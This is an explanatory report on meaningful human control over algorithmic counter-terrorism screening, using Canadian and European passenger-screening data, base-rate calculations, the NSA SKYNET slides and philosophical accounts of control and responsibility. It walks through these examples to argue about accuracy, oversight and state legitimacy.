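# Meaningful human control over AI-supported counter-terrorism decisions, and state legitimacy

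## How states use data analysis to find terrorism suspects

Security services and border agencies search large stores of personal data for people who may be involved in terrorism. Computers do most of the searching because there are many millions of records, and officials decide what to do about the people the computers pick out. An alert is an algorithm's output that marks a person as worth attention. An official who acts on an alert, for example by barring someone from a flight or placing them under closer surveillance, makes an AI-supported decision. Philosophers have begun to ask how much control people must keep over such decisions. The fullest answer so far is Scott Robbins's doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (2021).

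States have good reason to search data for terrorism suspects, since most would rather prevent an attack than respond to one, and prevention requires some idea of who might carry it out. In *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, McKendrick (2019) argues that accurate prediction could give a state less reason to monitor or restrict most people, because it would know better where to look. She also warns that automation removes a limit that cost and manpower used to place on surveillance.

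### From a booking to a border check

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which checks the work of the country's security bodies, studied how border officials screened air passengers between November 2020 and September 2021. Its *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one passenger through it.

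Mara, an invented traveller aged 29, is flying home to Toronto after four months abroad nursing her father. She bought her return ticket the day before the flight, once he could manage alone. Before she lands, her airline sends the border agency her Advance Passenger Information, which covers her identity and flight, and her Passenger Name Record, which contains the data about her in the airline's reservation system. In 2019–20 the agency received such data on 33.9 million inbound travellers.

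A program then compares Mara's data with a set of "scenarios". Each scenario is a combination of indicators that the agency's intelligence staff associate with a particular risk, and the program automatically refers any passenger who matches every indicator in a scenario to an officer. The real combinations are secret, though the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017) names age, gender, nationality, time spent abroad and travel patterns among the factors. Suppose that one scenario covers people under 35 who return from a certain region after more than three months, on a ticket less than two days old. Mara matches this scenario, so the program issues an alert, which contains nothing about her father.

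An officer now reviews Mara's case by running database queries, some compulsory and others discretionary. The original concern may fall away, which the agency calls "negation", or it may persist or grow. If it persists, the officer decides whether to issue a "target", an instruction to airport staff to examine Mara more closely when she arrives. The process therefore runs from data to alert to review to measure, and people make the decisions in the last two steps.

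The programme had 92 full-time posts, or one for roughly every 370,000 travellers at 2019–20 volumes. Self-service kiosks at Canadian airports have left border officers with fewer chances to assess travellers in person, and NSIRA found that the agency relied more heavily on screening before arrival as a result.

### Known suspects and whole populations

Traditional counter-terrorism investigations start with a partly discovered plot or a known suspect and trace contacts from there. As McKendrick describes the practice, investigators gain access to a person's data only if that person has a link to an existing investigation. Mara would have come to police attention this way if they had found her number in a suspect's phone. In the scenario, the state instead started with everyone on every inbound flight and looked for people it did not already suspect.

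Matching against a watchlist, a state's list of known or suspected terrorists, falls between these approaches, because the computer searches everybody's records but only for people the state has already named. On Canadian flights, an automated system compares passengers with the no-fly list, and if a possible match remains, an analyst at the transport ministry checks the result, according to the Government of Canada. The analyst only has to decide whether the passenger is the person on the list. The officer who reviews Mara's scenario match has a harder task, because there is no list to check her against.

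Searching a population requires bulk data, meaning data about many people, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Passenger records and nationwide telephone records are examples. Bulk collection became a public controversy in 2013, when the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American programmes. Agencies often replied that they had not "collected" much of the material, since their filters discarded it. Robbins therefore focuses on the filters. A filter that keeps all encrypted messages covers a vast and mostly harmless group of people, while one that keeps encrypted messages from Syria covers a smaller group, and each filter needs its own justification.

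### Rules and machine learning

The scenario that flagged Mara is a rule whose conditions people chose. Anyone with the list of conditions and her booking could check them by hand and reach the same result. With machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples. Developers typically collect records of past cases, label the ones that belong to the class they are looking for, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The program then uses those rules to sort new people.

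SKYNET, a US National Security Agency system known from leaked documents and reportedly in use in Pakistan in 2007, worked in this way. It used metadata from the phones of 55 million people. The model was given a small group of known terrorist couriers as examples, and it separated people whose phone use resembled the couriers' from everyone else. McKendrick concludes from its error rates that SKYNET was not effective in its own right, but she takes it as a sign that seemingly harmless data can have predictive value. Some systems use no labelled examples. The Israeli company ThetaRay sells banks software that looks for transactions that depart from the normal pattern, in the hope of catching money-laundering methods that no one has yet described.

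The difference matters for control because no person wrote the rule that a machine-learning model applies. If a scenario flags Mara, an official can at least look up which conditions she met. A learned model might give the official only a score, without reasons. Robbins holds that this is what makes human control a pressing problem, since even complicated older programs follow instructions that people gave them.

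A rule that people can understand can still be a bad one. NSIRA found that the Canadian agency could not consistently show an adequate justification for its indicators, several of which relate to age, sex or national origin. The manual method also had faults. Officers each used a personal "mental model" of high risk to pick out flights and passengers, and their record-keeping was even weaker.

### The data and the measures

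Besides passenger records, states use data from communications, banks and cameras. Communications provide metadata of the kind SKYNET used, as well as content, including voices. The National Security Agency has a system that can identify speakers in recorded calls, and a European project with the same aim also used social media and lawful intercepts. In many places, banks must report large cash deposits to the state, and 10,000 dollars is a common threshold. Robbins told Delta, the Delft university magazine, in 2021 that travellers entering the European Union are likely to go through a facial recognition check against a database of known or suspected terrorists.

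Social media posts are the hardest of the five kinds of data to use, because what they reveal depends so much on interpretation. Robbins cites a 2017 project that scored Twitter users by their sentiment towards words linked with terrorism, including "bomb", "ISIS" and "Muslim". On this measure, a Muslim who writes warmly about fellow Muslims is scored as more like a terrorist. American immigration officials wanted software that would search the internet to help vet visa applicants, but gave up in 2018 because nobody could sell them a working product. Their failure reflects what was on the market in 2018 and is little evidence of what current models could do.

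An alert has no effect until somebody acts on it. McKendrick notes that an experimental algorithm had marked the Manchester bomber as worth closer investigation before the 2017 attack. When officials do act, the lightest measure is usually closer surveillance, which the person may never discover. Placing someone on a watchlist is more serious, since it can affect every later journey and every encounter with the police. Restrictions on movement, such as refusing someone a visa or a seat on a plane, are more serious still. Under Canada's no-fly programme, officials tell the airline either that a passenger needs extra screening or that the passenger may not board, according to the Canadian broadcaster CKOM. Detention is more severe than these restrictions, and killing is the most severe measure and the only one that a later review cannot lift.

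### Uses on record in 2025 and 2026

Secrecy makes any account of current practice incomplete, and the public evidence is better for some measures than for others. Canada's no-fly list is well documented. NSIRA's *Review of the Passenger Protect Program and Secure Air Travel Act*, whose summary dates from February 2026, reports that centralised computer screening improved accuracy and reduced errors. The problems were in the work done by officials. Everyone on the list had met the criteria when they were listed, but officials kept some people on it without lawful justification and six times missed the legal deadline for the review required every 90 days.

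Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable*, a 2026 article by staff of the campaign groups Privacy International and Statewatch, cites press reports that American forces relied on AI to map bombing sites in Caracas during the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also cites earlier press revelations that the Israeli military used AI to select tens of thousands of suspected militants in Gaza as targets. Both governments described their operations as counter-terrorism. The Caracas case is less relevant to Mara's situation than the Gaza case, because AI was reportedly used there to map places, not to identify suspects.

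Infrastructure for screening ordinary travellers is spreading. The United Nations offers states a passenger-screening program, goTravel, which according to public information has no AI functions, though the UN has indicated that the next version may. Private firms already market border software that generates risk profiles. Just Security also notes that states automatically exchange watchlists, so one government's abusive listing of a journalist or an opponent could follow that person abroad.

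### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British weapons policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. A minister had assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper had suggested that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, provided the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so promising "human control" rules out almost nothing. The group called for *meaningful* control over each individual attack, which would require at least adequate information for those responsible, a positive human action to begin the attack, and accountability for its outcome.

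Roff and Moyes (2016) told diplomats in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, had coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and Heather Roff worked on it with him from 2014. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff recalls that Moyes privately called it a "political concept", designed to bring states to the negotiating table.

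*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people were already dropping the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", which left it unclear what humans were supposed to control. No treaty has settled this question. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to authorise treaty negotiations, with the United States and Russia among the opponents, and instead gave a group of experts two years to draft a text that may or may not be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control".

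Robbins applies the phrase "meaningful human control" to counter-terrorism as a whole. He writes that nobody should be labelled a terrorist because of an algorithm over which no human can claim some kind of control. This is much broader than control over an attack, which is a single event directed by a commander. An alert like Mara's is one of many and may lead to no action, and several people handle it before it harms anyone. Control might then mean control over the alert, the resulting measure, or the choice to use an algorithm for the task at all. Robbins particularly emphasizes this last choice because he thinks states too readily assume that a machine may take on any task as long as someone supervises it.

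He also argues, in part with the philosopher Adam Henschke, that the citizens of a state that uses the machine must consent to such tools and be assured that the tools are under control. This report examines the claim that a state loses part of its legitimacy, its right to rule its citizens, if it loses meaningful human control over these decisions or cannot assure its citizens that it has that control.

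## How much an algorithmic alert proves

An officer who receives an alert about Mara needs to know how likely it is that she is a terrorist. That likelihood depends partly on the program's quality, but more on how rare terrorists are among the people it searches.

### The base-rate calculation

The base rate is the share of the searched population who are in fact what the search is looking for. Recall is the share of those people whom the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system wrongly flags, and precision is the share of flagged people whom it flagged rightly. Developers usually report recall and the false-positive rate, because they can measure both on test cases. The officer needs the precision, which nobody can work out without at least a rough idea of the base rate:

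precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a border agency screens 10 million travellers, 100 of whom are real suspects. With a recall of 90%, the system flags 90 of them and misses 10. Even with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the almost 10 million innocent travellers. Its precision, the share of alerts that identify real suspects, is therefore 90 out of roughly 10,090, or about 0.9%. If each alert takes 20 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 3,360 hours, or roughly two years' work for one officer.

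If this system flagged Mara, the chance that she was a real suspect would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112. The alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds by 900, but she is still almost certainly innocent. The system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, and mistaking that rate for the chance that a flagged person is innocent is called the base-rate fallacy. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, cite an estimate that passenger screening in the European Union would produce 500,000 false positives a year even if it were 99.9% accurate. They add that removing bias from the system would not solve this problem.

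The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. Recall is 90% throughout.

| People searched | Real suspects | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,360 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 360 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 60 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 3,630 |
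| 10 million | 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% | 6,330 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1 | 99% | 30 |

When suspects are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the ratio of the base rate to the false-positive rate, so cutting the false-positive rate tenfold improves precision as much as raising the base rate tenfold. Only cutting the false-positive rate reduces the number of innocent people flagged. In practice, however, the base rate matters more because it varies so much. Engineers may be able to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of ten or a hundred, but the base rate can be ten thousand times higher in a group of people already linked to a plot than among all air passengers. The last row of the table describes such a group, where 99% of the program's alerts are correct, although 99% were wrong when it screened the 10 million. Better recall hardly helps. If the system caught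 all 100 suspects among the 10 million, precision would rise only to 1%.

### Robbins's three doubts

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for such a search, because in the example a program that never flagged anyone would classify 99.999% of travellers correctly. Robbins gives three reasons for doubting that machine learning can find terrorists, and he makes a similar point in explaining the first, that there are too few examples to learn from. Using the high end of a US State Department range, he puts the number of terrorists in the world at about 100,000, which he calls 0.000014% of the world's population. The correct figure is about 0.0013%, or one person in 78,000. He seems to have put a percent sign after the fraction, which makes terrorists look about a hundred times rarer than his estimate implies. The correction doesn't undermine his argument, since the correct figure is still close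 to the base rate in the example.

Robbins's second doubt concerns the trade-off between precision and recall. If developers tune a system to catch nearly every target, it will also flag more innocent people, and sparing those people means missing more targets. His example is "big luau", a phrase that American far-right extremists came to use when talking about killing police officers. A filter that catches the phrase will also catch Hawaiians inviting relatives to a pig roast. Robbins holds that precision and recall are always in tension. That is true when operators move a given model's alert threshold, but a better model or better data can improve both at once.

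Robbins also doubts that a model trained on past behaviour can keep detecting people who are trying to avoid it. Once members of terrorist groups learn that the state is watching phone records, they swap SIM cards, throw phones away after a few calls or move to encrypted apps such as Signal. Other people's habits change too, as they did when people moved from text messages to WhatsApp. An old model then finds fewer of its targets while still flagging innocent people.

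Officials can replace hand-written rules with new ones, and in Germany they seem to do so often. *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), an answer from the federal government to parliament, lists 83 travel patterns that the authorities were using to screen passengers in October 2025. Of these, 66 had been active for less than a year. A machine-learning model would need new examples of confirmed terrorists for each update, which raises the first difficulty again.

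### What the SKYNET slides show

Robbins's doubts can be compared with the record of SKYNET, the American system that scored phones in Pakistan. The agency's slides, dated June 2012 and published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones. Analysts used 80 features of each phone's travel and use, but had only seven known courier phones to learn from.

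The analysts tested the program by training it on six of the seven courier phones and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people, and then checking whether it could find the seventh. They repeated the test until each courier phone had been left out once. Their first method measured how closely a phone resembled the average courier's. When they set the threshold so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of the other phones. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, wrongly flagged 0.18% while missing the same share of couriers. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

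A false-alert rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones means 99,000 false alerts, and a rate of 0.008% means 4,400. The slides contain no estimate of the number of couriers. If there were 1,000, for example, precision would be about 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one.

Even these rates are less reliable than they look. In a test sample of 100,000 phones, 0.008% is eight phones. The recall figure is based on seven couriers, so finding one more or one fewer would shift it by 14 percentage points. The couriers the agency already knew about may also have resembled one another more than they resembled the ones it had yet to find.

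The top of the ranking encouraged the analysts more. The agency was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, whereas a random selection would have included fewer than one. This suggests that the program had detected a real pattern, but it does not show that the other 479 phones belonged to couriers, or even that the 21 did.

One high score shows how the method could go wrong. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. His job alone could therefore have made his phone's movements resemble a courier's. The slide also appears to give him a number in TIDE, the American government's database of known or suspected terrorists.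 If so, he was under suspicion before SKYNET scored him, and his score could have made that suspicion look better founded than it was.

The slides describe a test and some early leads, but do not connect any score to a strike. Some critics linked the program's errors to thousands of deaths, a claim that SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* disputed. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* noted that outsiders also do not know whether the agency later refined or dropped the method.

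### Error figures for European passenger records

European Union figures on passenger screening in daily use cover serious crime as well as terrorism. The European Commission (2020) reported that automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and that officials checked the results and passed on alerts for 0.11% of all passengers to the police and other authorities. In 2018 the shares were 0.25% and 0.04%. For every 10 million passengers, the 2019 rates mean 59,000 alerts, of which officials passed on 11,000.

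Officials therefore discarded 84% of the alerts in 2018 and 81% in 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union said the share was at least five in six in both years, which is slightly too high for 2019. An alert that survived review may show only that a passenger really is the person named in a police database, or fits a pattern well enough for another authority to take a look, so the remaining 16% to 19% doesn't measure the system's precision in finding terrorists. The system's recall, the share of terrorists it flags, is unknown because nobody can count the people it missed.

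The Commission concluded that the systems produce targeted results and leave the vast majority of travellers alone. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, replied that the Commission's few success stories had to be weighed against the mass of data the systems process. Both points are fair, and the percentages alone are not enough to choose between them.

The Bundesregierung's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) gives newer figures from Germany, where the authorities processed the records of 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. Comparison with databases produced 242,427 cases, and comparison with patterns 4,615. Officials confirmed and forwarded 100,406 of these cases, or about 41%. Many of the forwarded cases concerned objects the police were looking for, not people. The screening led to 1,556 arrests, all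 of people already wanted for arrest.

These statistics are of little use for judging alerts like Mara's, which come from a pattern rather than a name on a list. The German government did not report how many of the 4,615 pattern cases its officials confirmed, so outsiders cannot estimate a success rate.

People may be willing to accept far more false alerts than these systems produce. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would tolerate a false-positive rate of 14.7% in air travel. Among 10 million travellers, that would mean almost 1.5 million false alerts. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns' high trust in the authorities may explain the result, but they also question whether people can properly account for privacy harms to others.

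### Whether "terrorist" is something a machine can predict

The calculation so far assumes there is a fact about which 100 travellers are real suspects. The philosopher Adrian Yee objects that "terrorist" is too poorly defined for this. Definitions differ between governments and between agencies of the same government, and a review of more than 100 definitions found at most one common element, violence. Whether a violent act counts as terrorism often depends on whether the observer thinks it legitimate. Yee cites a 2014 Saudi law that treated calls for atheism as terrorism, and the arrest of people in the United States who had intended to give medical aid to al-Qaeda. Someone has to decide such cases before labelling the training examples, and the program then applies that person's judgement to everyone it searches. If people disagree about who is a terrorist, they will also disagree about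 which alerts were correct, and so about the system's precision.

Yee also argues that models of terrorism should agree with one another if they measure the same thing, but do not. His main comparison is weak because the two models perform different tasks. One predicted the type of weapon used in attacks with 95% accuracy, while the other predicted where attacks would happen and had a false-positive rate of up to 21%. He is more convincing about the data. In the database that most researchers use, nearly half of the attacks between 2002 and 2019 had unknown perpetrators, and the known ones may not be typical. The meaning of "terrorism" also shifts over time, so a model may continue to detect something that people no longer mean by the word.

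An agency can avoid part of this objection by choosing a narrower target. SKYNET's analysts were looking for one organisation's couriers, and people who disagree about what "terrorist" means could still agree on who those couriers were. But a narrower target means a lower base rate and fewer training examples.

Yee would still allow machine learning to identify known individuals, for example by their faces or from intercepted calls, if there is enough data about them. Looking for a known person such as Osama bin Laden doesn't require a general theory of terrorism. This would permit some watchlist matching but rule out SKYNET-style profiling and forecasts of attacks. The base rate still matters for matching. If a camera scans 10 million faces and the program mistakes one in a thousand for someone on the list, 10,000 people get a false match. An official can often correct such a mistake by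 checking a passport or a fingerprint.

### When an alert is only a reason to look further

Defenders of screening can reply that an alert is only a reason to look further and isn't meant to prove anything. EU law takes this approach and requires staff to check every automated match before anyone makes a decision that harms the passenger. The reply has force, because screening does something no agency could do by hand. In the example, the program narrows 10 million travellers to a group of about 10,000 that includes 90 of the 100 suspects.

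However, the reply holds only if the further look places little burden on the person. Spending twenty minutes on records the agency already has may meet this condition. Closer surveillance does not, and Robbins expects at least that when an algorithm labels someone a terrorist. If the official can then point only to the algorithm's result, the official is using the alert to justify a measure against that person.

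The reviewer also needs information that the program did not have. Suppose that reviewers in the example keep 90% of the real suspects and clear 95% of the innocent people. That leaves 81 suspects and 500 innocent travellers, a precision of 14%. To reach 50%, they would have to clear more than 99% of the innocent people. An officer who sees only Mara's booking cannot do this, because nothing in it distinguishes a woman who was nursing her father from one who was at a training camp. A short conversation with her might reveal the difference. Even then, false positives can survive the human check, as Wernick and colleagues note.

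Officials must also be able to drop the matter afterwards. If the alert stays on Mara's file and her next visit to her father triggers another, the second may look like confirmation, although it is only the same rule matching the same habits.

The reply fails completely when an alert alone triggers a serious measure. If the agency in the example barred every flagged traveller from flying, it would ground about 111 innocent people for every suspect.

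### What newer methods change

The error figures above come from database matching, fixed patterns and a random forest from 2012. Language models could improve on several of these figures. Developers can describe what they are looking for instead of supplying thousands of examples, which eases Robbins's first difficulty. A language model can also use context to tell a coded threat from an invitation to a pig roast, so it may have better recall and precision on written material. Because it can read a file in seconds, it could take over much of the 3,360 hours of review. However, if the same model issues and reviews the alerts, it is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

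None of this changes how rare terrorists are. To reach 50% precision in the example, a system with 90% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, or one false alert per 111,000 innocent people. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run the system on more than 330,000 innocent people without a false alert. They could easily find that many innocent people, but confirmed terrorists are much harder to find, so recall would remain uncertain. Yee's objection also still applies, because someone has to tell the model whom to count as a terrorist.

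A better model also cannot find information that is missing from its data. Mara's private messages might allow a language model to detect her father's illness, but the state would then have to search the messages of millions of travellers to clear people like her.

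## What "meaningful human control" has been taken to mean

Since most alerts in a search for terrorists are false, it matters a great deal what officials can do about them. Writers on meaningful human control broadly agree that its purpose is to give people enough control over a machine's output to be answerable for it, but they disagree about what that requires. Robbins sorts their proposals into two groups. Technology-centred accounts set requirements for the algorithm, for example that it must explain its outputs. Human-centred accounts give a person a place in the process and certain powers, such as stopping it.

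Robbins also gives an example that can be used to compare the accounts. An algorithm labels a man a terrorist because he regularly downloads Islamic State's magazine and searches for ways to evade surveillance. (The magazine Robbins names, *Inspire*, was in fact al-Qaeda's, but this doesn't affect the example.) An analyst who saw the same records might agree with the label, but would change her mind if she learned that the man is writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism. Suppose the label would put him on a watchlist and keep him off flights.

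### A person in or on the loop

The most obvious way to keep control is to put a human in the loop, so that nothing happens until a person approves the machine's output. The student then stays off the watchlist unless an analyst agrees to list him. If his file mentions the thesis, she will probably refuse. If it contains only the downloads and searches, she is judging the same evidence as the algorithm and will probably approve. A human is in the loop in both cases, so the arrangement by itself does not guarantee much. Robbins adds that even a well-informed analyst is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

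*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a further reason why being in the loop is not enough. A person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. The analyst can reject the student's alert, but she cannot change the training examples that led the algorithm to associate reading with guilt, so it will flag the next researcher too.

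With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless a person stops it. The student goes on the watchlist at once, and a supervisor can take him off. If nobody reads the alert, the student can still fly when a human is in the loop (as can a real terrorist), but not when a human is on the loop. The supervisor's attention is also likely to lapse. Robbins compares the supervisor to the owner of a self-driving car that has driven perfectly for six months, who no longer watches the road closely enough to take over in time. A supervisor who has never heard of a wrong listing may relax in the same way, even if many listings were wrong.

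Both arrangements are human-centred. Robbins does not object to having people in these positions, but he thinks it is disingenuous to hold them responsible for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

### Tracking and tracing

Technology-centred accounts base control on the design of the machine. One approach, machine ethics, would equip the program with moral reasoning so that it could determine that it should not list a scholar. Robbins regards this as giving up on control, because it hands the moral decision to the machine. Another approach is to make the program explain its outputs, so that an official could reject an alert based on an unacceptable reason, such as a person's ethnic appearance. In the student's case, the explanation would include his downloads and searches but not his thesis, which the program never used.

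Robbins also counts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account as technology-centred. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

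The tracking condition requires a decision-making system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, however many layers of software or devices separate people from the final effects.

The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have in the world, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

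Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven test for tracking by considering what the system would do if the facts were different, an idea they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. The program would flag the student if he were planning an attack, but it would also flag him if he were not, because his downloads look the same either way. It therefore fails to track the difference between studying terrorism and preparing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require perfect reliability, and they accept that the threshold for tracking may differ from one use to another.

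Robbins takes tracking to require the algorithm itself to stop classifying the student as a terrorist once the thesis comes to light. The original condition is wider, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators and their interfaces in the system that has to respond to reasons. An algorithm with no information about universities could belong to a controlled system, provided analysts reliably found out about theses and rejected the alerts. Tracing concerns what people understand. Their account therefore belongs partly in each of Robbins's groups.

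Tracing can fail even where everyone is competent. Suppose the developer knows how often the program wrongly flags researchers, but expects no blame for its use because she sees herself as only the supplier of a tool. The official who signs the listings expects blame, but doesn't know that the program makes this mistake. The condition fails because one person must understand both the program's weaknesses and their own responsibility for its use. As Robbins notes, this person need not know how the machine produced a particular output.

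Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. By the same reasoning, a government that deliberately built a program to stop scholars of terrorism from flying would be in control of the program. Citizens could blame the government, but its control would not protect the student.

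### Lists of conditions from the weapons debate

Amoroso and Tamburrini try to say more concretely what the people around a machine must do. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they assign these people three roles. A "fail-safe actor" prevents the machine's mistakes from causing unlawful harm. An "accountability attractor" can bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that no machine takes decisions about people's lives, bodies or property. For the student, this would mean that someone is there to notice the thesis, someone answers for the listing if the thesis is missed, and a person rather than a machine decides whether to ground him.

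Amoroso and Tamburrini also distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The right-hand column applies them to the student.

| Level | Weapon | Watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | An analyst finds the student through her own investigation and lists him |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | A program suggests several people and an analyst chooses whom to list |
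| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | A program selects the student and an analyst must approve |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can abort | A program lists the student and a supervisor can remove him |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | A program lists the student and nobody checks |

They argue that no single level suits every weapon, and propose if-then "bridge rules" that set the level according to what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A system that shoots down incoming missiles, for instance, may run at level 4 because it does not aim at people. Where states have not agreed on such an exception, level 1 or 2 applies. If the same default governed watchlists, a level 3 program, which would submit the student's name for approval, would need a special justification. Moving from level 2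 to level 3 changes the analyst's task from deciding who among several people deserves attention to deciding only whether she disagrees with the program.

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) looked for common ground in official statements, policy papers and academic work published between 2013 and 2021. He found five core elements: awareness, "weaponeering" (roughly, choosing the right weapon for the target), control of the context, prediction and accountability. They build on one another, since a person who understands the weapon and restricts where it operates can better predict what it will do.

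These elements apply fairly well to the student's case. Weaponeering would mean asking whether download records are a suitable way to find terrorists, and context control might mean keeping the program away from university networks. Prediction would mean foreseeing that the program will flag researchers and journalists. According to Kwik, awareness can fail because operators do not understand the system, trust it too much or know too little about the situation. An analyst who has not heard about the thesis knows too little about the situation, even if she understands the software well.

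Such lists are mainly human-centred, but they include some requirements on the technology. Amoroso and Tamburrini, for example, also want designers to build weapons that give operators understandable information and reasons for each proposed target.

### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can control a machine they can neither guide nor stop once it is running. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander can send it out at night, when farmers and builders are at home, and restrict it to a small area for a short time. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander was in control of the weapon, though not of the outcome, because the commander knew of the risk and accepted it. In Wood's view, control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows, not on their approving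 each shot.

Wood therefore rejects the tracking condition. A smart thermostat that keeps a room comfortable for its owner has no information about a visiting colleague who will fall ill in the cold, so it fails to respond to a moral reason. Yet the owner controls it and is to blame for forgetting to change the setting. The example counts most against Robbins's reading, which requires the machine itself to respond. If the owner is part of the system, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wider wording allows, the system could have responded, because the owner could have turned up the heating.

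Officials could protect the student with similar limits. They could restrict the program to people who read propaganda and also sent money to a known group, or let every entry expire after a month. If they set no such limits, despite knowing that the program could not tell researchers from recruits, then they have lost control of it according to the tracking account. On Wood's account, they controlled the program but used it negligently, so they cannot use a lack of control as an excuse.

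Wood is more worried about programs that advise people than about weapons that act alone. He calls a machine "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has already decided, and "will-offloading" if it leads the person to stop deciding. His main example of will-offloading is decision-support software, because people see its recommendation before they decide and tend to defer to it. A program that proposes names for a watchlist is decision-support software, so Wood's argument implies that an unsupervised weapon may be under better control than such a program, even when an analyst approves every name.

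Wood considers the objection that senior officials set the parameters of advisory software just as commanders set those of weapons. He replies that a commander must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the software's user becomes involved only after it has made a recommendation. This reply is unconvincing for the Canadian passenger scenarios, because intelligence staff choose their conditions before any traveller matches them. It is stronger for a learned model, because officials choose the training examples and the threshold but not the rule the model learns. Wood also accepts that good design and training can keep advisory software from replacing its users' judgement.

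Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that advance limits are usually enough. They accept what they call "boxed autonomy" only where the limits on space and time are so tight that each targeting decision can reliably be traced to a person. Their example is the British Brimstone missile, which could search for its own targets inside a designated area. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had the missile modified so that a person could select the target. A program that searches a whole population for years has no such tight limits on space and time. Control would have to depend mostly on limits on its data and on the measures that may follow an alert.

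Control in advance doesn't fit neatly into either of Robbins's groups, because people choose the limits but often rely on technical restrictions to enforce them. His own proposal, an "envelope" of known limits on a system's data, outputs and use, is also a form of control in advance.

### Oversight, explanation, accuracy and accountability

Control often comes with oversight, explainability, accuracy or accountability, and any of these is easily mistaken for control. An inspector who reads the watchlist once a year and reports errors to parliament, but cannot remove a name, has oversight without control. An explainable program may show an analyst exactly which downloads raised the student's score, but she does not control the listing if it has already taken effect and only another agency can lift it.

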